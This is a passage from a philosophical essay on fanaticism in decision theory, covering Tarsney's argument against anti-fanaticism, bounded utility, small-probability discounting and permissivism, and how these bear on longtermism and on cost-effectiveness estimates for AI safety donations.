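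Kowalczyk's proposed solution is that our concept of "better" is indeterminate in infinite cases. Galileo noticed that there seem to be fewer square numbers than whole numbers, since many whole numbers are not squares, but you can pair them off one to one. This needn't mean that our idea of "fewer" is defective for finite collections, because there may be several equally good ways to extend it to infinite ones. Likewise, there may be several equally good ways to extend "better" to infinitely many possible people, all of which agree that fanaticism about rescues is true. This answers the complaint that the restrictions are arbitrary, but only for someone who already accepts the principles when the numbers are finite. Defenders of bounded utility don't, because with enough people on both islands, they will take the boat to the small one.

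## Tarsney's proof against anti-fanaticism, and the middle position

Tarsney argues that anti-fanaticism is wrong, from much weaker premises than Wilkinson or Kowalczyk need. Someone who rejects every argument for fanaticism may therefore still have reason to reject anti-fanaticism. Tarsney's paper, published in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in 2024, reaches the same conclusion as the 2023 working paper.

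### Small shifts in middling probabilities

Real choices are seldom between a certainty and a tiny chance, though philosophers usually test fanaticism on choices like that. On election day, your candidate may have a 50 percent chance of winning, which your vote would raise very slightly. If you stay at home and watch television for an hour instead, you get that hour plus whatever election result would have happened without your vote. So you are choosing between a small improvement that you are sure of and a tiny shift of probability from a much worse outcome to a much better one.

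Tarsney compares the two kinds of choice. Let ε be a very small number, such as one in a million, so that 1/ε is a million.

| Certainty or long shot | Probability 1 − 2ε | Probability 2ε |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | 0 | 1/ε |

| Sure gain or small shift | Probability 0.5 − ε | Probability 0.5 + ε |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain | 1/ε + 1 | 1 |
| Small shift | 0 | 1/ε |

In the second table, doing nothing gives you 1/ε in the left column and 0 in the right. The sure gain adds 1 to both. The small shift moves the large prize to the slightly likelier column, which raises its probability by 2ε. In both tables, the riskier option adds 2ε × 1/ε = 2 to the expected value and the sure gain adds only 1, so expected value theory favours the riskier option each time. But no outcome in the second table is improbable, so an anti-fanatic who objects only to tiny probabilities has no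 grounds for rejecting the small shift, although it seems just as fanatical as the long shot.

Tarsney therefore thinks anti-fanatics need a broader principle, General Anti-Fanaticism. On this principle, there is some improvement and some probability p above zero such that you must always prefer getting that improvement for certain to moving a probability of p or less from one outcome to a better one. This holds whatever the two outcomes are, and however likely the better one already is.

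In symbols, let ⟨a, q, b⟩ be the prospect that gives outcome a with probability q and outcome b otherwise. Let I(a) be outcome a with the improvement added, and let ≻ mean "is preferred to". Then rationality requires that, for some I and some p > 0,

⟨I(a), q, I(b)⟩ ≻ ⟨a, q + p′, b⟩

for every a better than b, every q below 1, and every p′ that exceeds neither p nor 1 − q. When q is 0, you are comparing I(b) for certain with a small chance of a, which is the simple version of anti-fanaticism again. The full principle has a second half about bad outcomes, on which you must sometimes accept a small shift of probability towards a disaster, however terrible, to avoid a certain worsening.

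### Three trades to a certain loss

The proof has three premises besides General Anti-Fanaticism:

- No Best Outcome: for every outcome, there is a better one.
- Minimal Dominance: if one outcome is better than another, you must prefer getting the better one for certain to getting the worse one for certain.
- Acyclicity: if you prefer B to A, C to B, and so on along a series, you must not prefer A to the last member.

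Suppose there are three equally likely states of the world, and (1, 5, 5) stands for a prospect that gives 1 in the first state and 5 in the other two. Each number is how many times a starting outcome has been improved. Suppose also that an anti-fanatic's threshold p is 1/3, which is absurdly high but keeps the example short.

| If you did nothing | Shift 1/3 of the probability | Improve every outcome |
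|---|---|---|
| (0, 4, 4) | P0 = (4, 4, 4) | P1 = (1, 5, 5) |
| (1, 1, 5) | P1 = (1, 5, 5) | P2 = (2, 2, 6) |
| (2, 2, 2) | P2 = (2, 2, 6) | P3 = (3, 3, 3) |

In each row, General Anti-Fanaticism requires you to prefer the sure improvement, so you must prefer P1 to P0, P2 to P1 and P3 to P2. But P0 gives 4 for certain and P3 gives 3 for certain. Because there is no best outcome, a fourth improvement always makes things better, so Minimal Dominance requires you to prefer P0 to P3. Your preferences then form a cycle, which violates Acyclicity.

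For a threshold of 1/n, the same construction uses n states and n trades. Buffon's threshold was 1 in 10,000, so the circle takes 10,000 trades. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) traces that threshold to the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Someone who ignores only differences below 10^-15 need not have a circle shorter than 10^15 trades, which would take more than 30 million years at one trade a second.

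The loss can be much larger than one improvement. General Anti-Fanaticism applies no matter how good the better outcome is, so the series could also be (100, 100, 100), (1, 101, 101), (2, 2, 102), (3, 3, 3).

An anti-fanatic might object to the table's first column. P1 is the cautious choice in the first row and the risky choice in the second, because the result of doing nothing has changed. Tarsney assumes that only the probabilities of the outcomes matter, and that we should care how well things turn out, not how much difference we make. Someone who cares about the difference they make can reject that assumption. But rejecting it doesn't help if "doing nothing" means keeping the prospect you now hold. Each trade then gains you 1 in two of the states and loses you 3 in the other, so you make all three trades and end up with P3. A fixed point of comparison would stop the series of trades,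 but Kosonen shows that it has other problems.

### Denying a premise

Few people would deny No Best Outcome. An extreme negative utilitarian, who thinks only suffering counts, might say an empty world is the best possible, and Leibniz thought the actual world is the best possible. The premise doesn't require value or utility to be unbounded, since each further improvement can add less than the one before. Tarsney knows of nobody who denies Minimal Dominance.

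That leaves Acyclicity. Its usual defence is the money pump, in which someone with circular preferences pays a little for each trade and ends up with what they started with, but less money. Levi, in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (online 2022), argues that such arguments fail. One difficulty is that a person who foresees the whole series may refuse to start. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Johan Gustafsson has devised a "universal" pump to deal with this, because the standard one works only on people who don't reason backwards from the end. In any case, someone whose shortest circle has 10^15 steps would be hard to exploit.

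The length of the circle is less reassuring if all the prospects are available at once. If the anti-fanatic is offered P0, P1, P2 and P3 together, they will prefer one of the others to whichever they pick. The same is true with 10^15 prospects, and nobody has to trick them for this to happen. Tarsney doesn't entirely dismiss denying Acyclicity, but considers it a very serious drawback.

The proof resembles an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit about adding up small benefits. Suppose you think it better to give one person an extra year of life than to give any number of people an extra minute. Now suppose you make this choice a million times for the same million people, with a different person in line for the year each time. Always choosing the year gives everyone one extra year, but always choosing the minutes gives everyone a million minutes, which is almost two years. Anti-fanatics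 have the opposite preference to Parfit's opponents, since they favour a small benefit in every state and his opponents favour a large benefit for one person.

Parfit's opponents can choose examples in which small benefits never add up to the large one. They can say, for instance, that no number of licks of a lollipop is worth a close friendship. Anti-fanatics can't reply in the same way, because they would have to say that no number of small shifts in probability adds up to certainty, and a million shifts of one in a million do add up to certainty.

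### Bounded utility near the ceiling

Bounded utility satisfies Acyclicity and, in its usual form, the other premises too, so it must sometimes favour a tiny shift in probability from a bad outcome to a good one over a sure improvement. Suppose utility has a ceiling of 1, the bad outcome is worth 0, and the bad outcome with the improvement is worth 0.001. Suppose also that the good outcome is so close to the ceiling that improving it adds almost nothing. The sure improvement is then worth about 0.001 multiplied by the chance of the bad outcome, whereas a one-in-a-million shift from bad to good is worth about 0.000001 whatever that chance is. The shift is therefore worth more when the chance of the bad outcome is below about one in a thousand.

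| Chance of the good outcome to begin with | Sure improvement | One-in-a-million shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 50% | 0.0005 | 0.000001 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 99.99% | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 |

The shift is better once the good outcome is more than 99.9 percent likely. The same happens in Beckstead and Thomas's example of a utopia with a doubtful history. With these numbers, though, bounded utility still favours the sure improvement by 500 to 1 when the chances are even, so its failure, though real, doesn't extend to every case that resembles a vote.

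A defender could let utility reach its upper bound, for example by assigning utility 1 to every outcome at least as good as a trillion long and happy lives. No shift can then beat an improvement large enough to bring every outcome up to that level. But you would have to be indifferent between a trillion such lives for certain and two trillion for certain, which violates Minimal Dominance. Tarsney finds this implausible, although someone who already accepts that further lives add almost nothing may find it a small step to say that they add nothing.

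### Ways to ignore small probabilities

Small-probability discounting has a problem even without Tarsney's proof. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a 1/2 chance of ten happy years covers a huge number of slightly different lives, each of them very unlikely. If you treat each life as a separate outcome and ignore the improbable ones, you ignore them all. Kosonen suggests grouping equally good outcomes instead, but this fails if, for example, a dart can land on any of infinitely many points that are each worth a different amount.

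Grouping doesn't prevent another problem. Suppose you ignore outcomes with a probability below 3 percent, and a machine picks a whole number from 1 to 100.

| Prospect | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B pays at least as much as A whatever the number, and more if it is 50. But the chance of $100 is 1 percent with A and 2 percent with B, so you ignore it in both. That leaves A with $10 on 50 of the remaining 99 numbers, worth $5.05 on average, and B with $10 on 49 of the remaining 98, worth $5. So you choose A. Kosonen shows that you make the same mistake if you compare each prospect with a fixed point, getting nothing, and ignore the unlikely states in which that prospect makes a difference.

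You could instead compare prospects two at a time and ignore any state whose probability is too low. This ranks B above A, but it creates a circle with only three steps. Let the threshold be 2 percent, so that you ignore anything less likely than that:

| Prospect | 1 | 2 | 3–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| D | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| E | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

C beats D because its 2 percent chance of $1,000 counts and is worth $20. D beats E because you ignore E's 1 percent chance. But E beats C. E and C differ on 2 but not on 1, so 1 and 2 are now separate states with a probability of 1 percent each. You ignore both, and in the remaining states E pays $1 and C pays nothing.

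Beckstead and Thomas offer tail discounting as a repair. You order a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and ignore a fixed slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. How finely you divide the outcomes then no longer matters, and A no longer beats B. The cut-off still produces odd results. If it is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize beats any sure good, though it is barely more likely than a chance you would ignore. And, as with any fixed threshold, a vast prize with a probability just below the cut-off is no better than a trivial one with a probability just above it.

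Tail discounting also doesn't help with small shifts in probability. If your candidate has a 50 percent chance of winning and your vote adds a billionth, the added probability is far from either tail, so it counts as much as it does under expected value theory.

Kosonen has a further objection, which concerns choices made in stages. Suppose you ignore 1 percent at each end and consider these two prospects:

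- F: a 98 percent chance of $1 and a 2 percent chance of nothing.
- G: a 99 percent chance of $1 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million.

You prefer G, because the loss falls in the part you ignore. Suppose G comes in two stages. You have a 98 percent chance of getting $1 at once, and a 2 percent chance of facing a coin toss that either wins you $1 or loses you $1 million. If you reach the toss, you may walk away with nothing, and you would. But that means you actually hold F, which you like less than G. So you will pay a small fee beforehand for a version of G that doesn't let you walk away, although you could have had G for free by declining to pay and then accepting the toss.

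You could avoid the fee by resolving in advance to accept the toss, but then you would risk $1 million on a coin toss to win $1. Kosonen, who develops the case against discounting in *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024), thinks no reasonable view recommends this. Kosonen also notes that unbounded utility leads to money pumps, as in Russell and Isaacs's story of Lin and the tickets, so the fanatic has no clear advantage here.

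Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, generalises the difficulty. In some lotteries every outcome is improbable but none seems negligible, so anyone who discounts small probabilities needs a procedure for deciding which outcomes to ignore. Cibinel argues that any such procedure either gives fanatical verdicts or leads to circular preferences. Tail discounting, on Tarsney's analysis, is fanatical about shifts in the middle of the range, while comparing states two at a time leads to the circular preferences among C, D and E.

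A different proposal limits which low probabilities we may ignore. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, distinguishes low objective chances from low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. Someone who rounds down only the second kind would give full weight to a ticket in a raffle they knew to be fair, however many tickets there were. They would avoid the circle in that case, but only because they are not anti-fanatics about known chances.

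Tarsney constructs a version of discounting, called quantile discounting, that satisfies General Anti-Fanaticism. It compares two prospects percentile by percentile, from the worst 1 percent of each to the best 1 percent of each. If one prospect is better over a large enough range of percentiles, and the other is better over a range no larger than some small threshold, you prefer the first, however large the differences are. You therefore always prefer a sure improvement to a small shift, because the improvement raises almost every percentile and the shift raises only a few.

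With a threshold of 1/3, this rule ranks P1 above P0, P2 above P1 and P3 above P2, because each is better over two thirds of the range. But it also ranks P0 above P3, so the rankings form a cycle. The rule works rather like a majority vote among percentiles, in which each percentile counts equally however large the difference in value there, and majority voting is well known to produce such cycles.

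### Having no preference

The proof also yields a kind of fanaticism, but only with two stronger premises, transitivity and completeness. Completeness requires that for any two prospects, you either prefer one or are indifferent. If each of P1, P2 and P3 were at least as good as the prospect before it, then by transitivity P3 would be at least as good as P0, which it isn't. So at some step the later prospect is not at least as good as the earlier one, and by completeness you must prefer the earlier one. At that step you favour a shift in probability over a sure improvement.

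This conclusion is weak. For any improvement and any small probability, some such shift is preferable for some pair of outcomes and some starting probability, but the argument doesn't identify the pair or the starting probability. Bounded utility meets this condition, and few people would call it fanatical. It also satisfies all the argument's premises without requiring us to prefer every long shot with a large enough prize, so those premises can't establish fanaticism in its original form.

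Tarsney doubts completeness, and recommends permissivism to people who find fanaticism counterintuitive. This permissivism must let you have no preference at some of the steps, rather than let you adopt General Anti-Fanaticism as your own policy, which would make your preferences circular. Having no preference isn't the same as being indifferent, which is why a free sticker didn't settle the choice between the hike and the theatre.

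A person with gaps in their preferences could still trade their way from P0 to P3, so Tarsney adds a rule. The person starts with only the preferences that dominance requires, such as P0 over P3. Whenever they choose one prospect over another, they must from then on treat the chosen one as at least as good as the other, and accept whatever follows by transitivity. If they trade P0 for P1 and then P1 for P2, they must treat P2 as at least as good as P0. Since P0 is better than P3, they must also treat P2 as better than P3, and so refuse to trade P2 for P3.

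The rule gives little guidance. If you are deciding whether to vote or watch television, and your past choices don't bear on the matter, the rule counts either choice as rational. That may be right, but it doesn't settle how much weight to give a small probability.

The rule also protects you only from a loss that is completely certain. Suppose there are a million equally likely states, and you start with 10 billion improvements in each. After 999,999 trades, you have 999,999 improvements in every state but one, about a ten-thousandth of what you began with, and slightly more than 10 billion in the remaining state. The last trade would give you exactly a million for certain. The rule requires you to refuse it and keep a long shot that any anti-fanatic would want to give up. You could avoid this by starting with more preferences, including one for the original 10 billion over that long shot.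 But then you would have to stop trading earlier, rejecting a sure improvement for the sake of a tiny shift. Tarsney concedes that pushing anti-fanaticism as far as consistency allows may be unreasonable, though not obviously irrational.

The dependence on past choices is harder to accept. Two people with the same beliefs, values and options can have different obligations because one of them has traded before. Kosonen rejects the resolution to accept the coin toss partly because it conflicts with the principle that only what lies ahead should matter to a choice. A permissivist can reply that choosing is often how we settle what we prefer, and that someone who has given up a career in law for music has a new reason to stay with music. But by the last trade P0 is permanently unavailable, and it isn't clear why it should still stop you from making an exchange you would otherwise be free to make.

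## What the dispute means for the far future and for work on AI risk

The calculation that worries opponents of fanaticism most is Nick Bostrom's, from 2013. It concerns existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example by killing everyone. Bostrom estimated that a civilisation spread among the stars could support at least 10^52 lives in digital form. He then gave this figure only a 1 percent chance of being right, and asked what it would be worth to cut the risk of catastrophe by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. His answer, which Tarsney quotes, was a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. The sum goes like this:

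- Expected lives at stake: 10^52 × 1/100 = 10^50
- Cut in risk: 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^-20
- Expected lives saved: 10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30

Bostrom's figure of a hundred billion times a billion lives is 10^20, which is ten billion times smaller than his inputs imply. Correcting the error strengthens his argument, but it also shows how little the exact numbers matter when the stakes are this large. A 10^-30 cut in risk would still save 10^20 lives in expectation.

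Reasoning like this seems open to abuse. In a story by Balfour that Kosonen retells, a stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make Earth uninhabitable. He says the brewery that makes one of the pub's ales also develops vaccines, and needs another £2 for its electricity bill. He has left his wallet at home, he says, but Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint.

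### Fanaticism as an objection to longtermism

Longtermism is the view that the best thing to do depends mostly on effects on the far future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a strong version of this view and count everything more than about a century away as the far future. Their benchmark for near-term good is bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, so $1 billion would save about 250,000 people.

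Their figures for AI, as Kosonen reports them, are deliberately cautious. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the next hundred years at 0.1 percent or more, and suppose that $1 billion of safety work would remove at least a hundredth of that risk. The money then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, about 10^14 people are yet to live. The expected number of lives saved is then a billion, 4,000 times as many as with the bednets.

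Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most pressing objections to their view, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper. They also concede that their argument may depend on its assumption about very small probabilities. One of their replies is that denying fanaticism has implausible consequences. That is true, but accepting it does too, and under permissivism people can do neither. Longtermists would have a stronger case if it didn't depend on very small probabilities.

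### Which probabilities are tiny

The calculation depends on three probabilities that people often conflate: the chance that a catastrophe happens, the chance that your contribution prevents it, and the chance that the future you save is enormous.

None of the estimates Kosonen collects for the chance of an AI catastrophe is tiny. The philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, and the risk from AI at 1 in 10. In a survey of AI experts published in 2018, the median answer was a 5 percent chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The survey predates today's AI systems, so it is a poor guide to what experts think now. Even Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 0.1 percent is ten times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000.

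The chance that one donor prevents the catastrophe is tiny. If you give $10,000 to AI safety, a hundred-thousandth of $1 billion, your chance of preventing it is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.00001, or 1 in 10 billion.

Whether you may ignore the donation's small chance of mattering depends on whose threshold you use. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, because nobody worries about that difference. Condorcet and Buffon would both ignore the donation. Monton sets the threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of fifty tails in a row. The donation's chance of mattering is 200,000 times higher than Monton's threshold, so he can't ignore it.

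Greaves and MacAskill list scenarios in which the future contains from 10^14 to 10^45 lives, the largest of which involve digital minds throughout the Milky Way. They think it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that space settlement or digital minds will never happen. They may be right, but the largest scenarios account for almost all of the expected number of future lives. Even a 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10^32 to that number. Someone who accepts the expected-value argument may therefore be relying almost entirely on the possibilities they know least about.

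Kosonen's figures show which causes depend on those possibilities. Each row compares what a $10,000 donation would achieve with the 2.5 lives it would save if spent on bednets. The figures assume a population of 11 billion people who live for 80 years each.

| Cause | Cut in extinction risk this century | Future lives needed to beat bednets | How long humanity must be expected to last |
|---|---|---|---|
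| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |

Unlike the case for asteroid detection, the case for AI safety doesn't depend on a vast future, and it may not depend on future people at all. If the risk from AI is 1 in 10, as Ord thinks, then the same proportional cut gives your $10,000 donation a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe. With about 8 billion people alive today, the donation would save 80 lives in expectation, compared with 2.5 if it went to bednets. If the risk is 0.1 percent, Greaves and MacAskill's figure, it would save only 0.8, and the case would again depend on later generations.

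### What each view advises

With these numbers, expected value theory favours AI safety over bednets. A more cautious fanatic might require a larger payoff before accepting odds of 1 in 10 billion.

If utility is bounded, the answer depends on where the ceiling is. Suppose each future life adds one unit of utility until the total reaches 10 trillion, after which further lives add nothing. A 1 in 10 billion cut in the risk is then worth up to 1,000 units, far more than 2.5 lives. Bostrom's cut of 10^-20 is worth at most a ten-millionth of a unit, however many people could live in the future. So someone with bounded utility can reject Bostrom's argument and still support work on AI risk, as long as the ceiling is above 25 billion lives.

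Under tail discounting, even a small risk of extinction still counts. You ignore only the best and worst outcomes, and Kosonen argues that extinction is probably neither. The future might be worse than extinction, if it contains enough human and animal suffering, or it might be much better. If both possibilities are likely enough, extinction falls in the middle of the range and counts in full.

Giving to AI safety also makes the kind of small shift in probability that Tarsney compares to voting, because humanity has a middling chance of survival whether or not you give. Someone who refuses all such shifts on principle ends up with circular preferences.

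Tarsney adds that if history is very sensitive to small events, everything you do may have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. The probability of making a difference would then be substantial, and only the gap between the two chances would be small.

A permissivist can give to either cause without being irrational.

### When everyone ignores a small chance

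The best hope for someone who wants to use discounting against longtermism is to ignore the chance of making a difference. Kosonen describes how this would work by dividing the possibilities into three:

- An AI catastrophe happens whatever you do (about 0.001).
- A catastrophe happens unless you donate (1 in 10 billion).
- No catastrophe happens whatever you do (about 0.999).

If you ignore the 1 in 10 billion, the donation achieves nothing, and you should buy bednets. Kosonen replies with a case about an asteroid:

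1. An asteroid will almost certainly hit Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of succeeding, and firing one has a small cost. If enough of them fire, one will probably succeed.
2. If all the operators ignore their own tiny chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.
3. People who discount small probabilities must therefore consider the chance that they make a difference together, or else accept a theory that leads them all to disaster.
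4. If they consider their joint chance, $1 billion of AI safety work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which Kosonen thinks is too high to ignore.
5. If they don't, their way of discounting is implausible and gives no good reason to reject longtermism.

Defenders of discounting already accept something like this within one person's life. Monton and Smith say you should assess similar choices together, which would explain why it makes sense to wear a seat belt on every short drive. Kosonen extends the idea from one person's choices to many people's.

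The extension is harder to justify. A reader commenting on an online *Summary* of Kosonen's paper asks why a utilitarian should care about the joint probability at all. You can't choose what everyone else does, so the joint probability isn't a feature of any option you have. One of several possible answers Kosonen mentions is evidential decision theory, under which you should choose the act that would be the best news. If other donors think as you do, your giving is evidence that they will give too. But this applies only to people whose choices resemble yours.

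Even the joint probability may be too small. One in 100,000 is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. The separate chances may also not be independent, as with the positronium research. If AI safety depends on a single unlikely fact, such as that a particular line of research can work, adding donors won't raise the joint chance above the probability of that fact.

### Disputes about the estimates

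Some critics object to the numbers rather than the decision theory. The 2020 blog post *against longtermism* complains that by "fiddling with the numbers" longtermists could justify cutting the funding of any charity. The complaint is fair when the estimate assumes 10^52 future lives. With the more modest figures for AI, the result depends mostly on the guess that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk, which nobody can test the way researchers test bednets.

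The philosopher David Thorstad, whose work Kosonen discusses, questions how much value we should expect the future to hold. Suppose each century of human existence is worth v, and the risk of catastrophe is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, and removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds f × v. Removing all of it would add only the value of one extra century, because the same risk returns in the next. If 11 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years, a century is worth about 14 billion lives.

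This model greatly reduces the number of future lives we can expect, but it doesn't rule out funding AI safety. If the total risk is 1 in 6 per century, humanity can expect about six more centuries after surviving this one, or some 80 billion lives. A 1 in 10 billion chance of saving them is worth about 8 lives, roughly three times what bednets achieve. If the risk from AI alone is 1 in 10, it is worth about 800 lives. These are ordinary comparisons between charities, and a new estimate of what the money buys could reverse the first one.

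To recover astronomical estimates of value, a longtermist has to argue that the danger is temporary, lasting perhaps a few centuries, and that humanity will be much safer afterwards. Ord thinks humanity can reach such safety, but Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. Pessimism about risk doesn't help the longtermist, since a higher risk in every century means a shorter expected future.

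### Uncertainty about the universe

People who reject fanaticism may still have to accept some long shots. The Egyptology argument used Tarsney's idea that a gamble can stochastically dominate a sure thing if you are uncertain enough about the value of everything else. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Tarsney works out how widely this idea applies.

Suppose an option has a 1/2 chance of causing one death and a chance p of saving two lives. Its expected value is better than that of doing nothing when p is above 0.25. Now suppose you care about the total value of the world and are 95 percent sure that the part you can't affect lies within 500 lives of your best guess. If your uncertainty tails off slowly enough, the option also stochastically dominates doing nothing when p is above about 0.252, so you are required to take it. If the option could save 2,000 lives instead of two, it would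 have the better expected value when p is above 0.00025, but you wouldn't be required to take it on grounds of stochastic dominance until p reached about 0.003, twelve times as high. You therefore have almost no freedom to depart from expected value over ordinary risks, but much more over tiny chances of large benefits.

A gamble on a vast prize can dominate saving one life for certain only if the chance of winning is at least roughly 1 divided by the width, in lives, of the range that holds half your uncertainty about the total value of the universe. Tarsney thinks that range is at least a billion lives wide for anyone who cares about this total, which gives a threshold of about 1 in 10^9 or lower. Below the threshold, you are not required to take the gamble, however large the prize.

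The threshold rises in proportion to the sure good you give up. For the 2.5 lives that bednets would save, it is about 2.5 in a billion, and the $10,000 AI donation doesn't meet it. But if your uncertainty spans more than about 25 billion lives, the donation does meet the threshold. Tarsney argues that this uncertainty should span far more than a billion lives. The observable universe holds at least 200 billion galaxies, the whole universe is larger by an unknown factor, and nobody knows how many beings it contains or whether their lives are good.

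This result also applies to people with bounded utility if they value the universe's total, because bounded utility obeys stochastic dominance. Tarsney thinks the principle has better support than our intuitions about long shots, so the result would be a surprising discovery about which long shots we should take, not a reason to doubt the principle.

Someone who cares only about the effects of their own actions can resist Tarsney's argument, because they have no uncertain background value to add to those effects. Someone who thinks the probabilities of extreme outcomes shrink as fast as in a normal distribution can also resist it, though Tarsney finds such confidence about the extremes hard to justify. The most serious difficulty for the argument is that the universe may be infinite. Tarsney admits to having little to say about that case, except that it threatens expected value theory at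 least as much.

### Uncertainty about morality

Beckstead and Thomas's argument starts from doubt about which moral theory is true. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that every theory you find at all credible ranks prospects by expected utility, and that your own preferences do too. They add that if all these theories agree that A is at least as good as B, you shouldn't prefer B, and if one of them also says that A is better, you should prefer A. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that your utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

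u = α1u1 + α2u2 + ... + αnun

Every weight α is above zero, so if any one of the theories has no upper limit on utility, your own utility has no upper limit either, and your preferences are fanatical.

Suppose you are nearly sure of a theory on which utility runs from 0 to 1, but give a little credence to one that counts each life as one unit without limit. You choose the option with the highest weighted sum of expected utilities across the two theories, and the second theory's weight is a billionth. Saving one life for certain then scores barely more than 1 at most. A 1 in 10 billion chance of 10^20 lives scores at least 10^-10 × 10^-9 × 10^20, which is 10. You should therefore take the gamble, even though the theory you are nearly sure of may forbid it.

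This is hard to avoid by giving the unbounded theory zero credence, since many standard theories put no limit on value and the alternatives have problems of their own. Beckstead and Thomas treat the result partly as an objection to using expected utility for moral uncertainty. Some philosophers hold that there are no interesting rules about how to act under moral uncertainty, which would remove the argument's starting assumption. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) considers other responses, including bounded value functions, different attitudes to risk, and normalization, which puts the competing theories on a common scale.

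Another way to avoid fanaticism is to follow whichever theory you find most credible and ignore the rest. Someone who is 51 percent confident in a bounded theory could then refuse the gamble. But if a new argument lowered that confidence to 49 percent and made an unbounded theory the most credible, they would have to accept any gamble with a large enough prize, however small the chance of winning.
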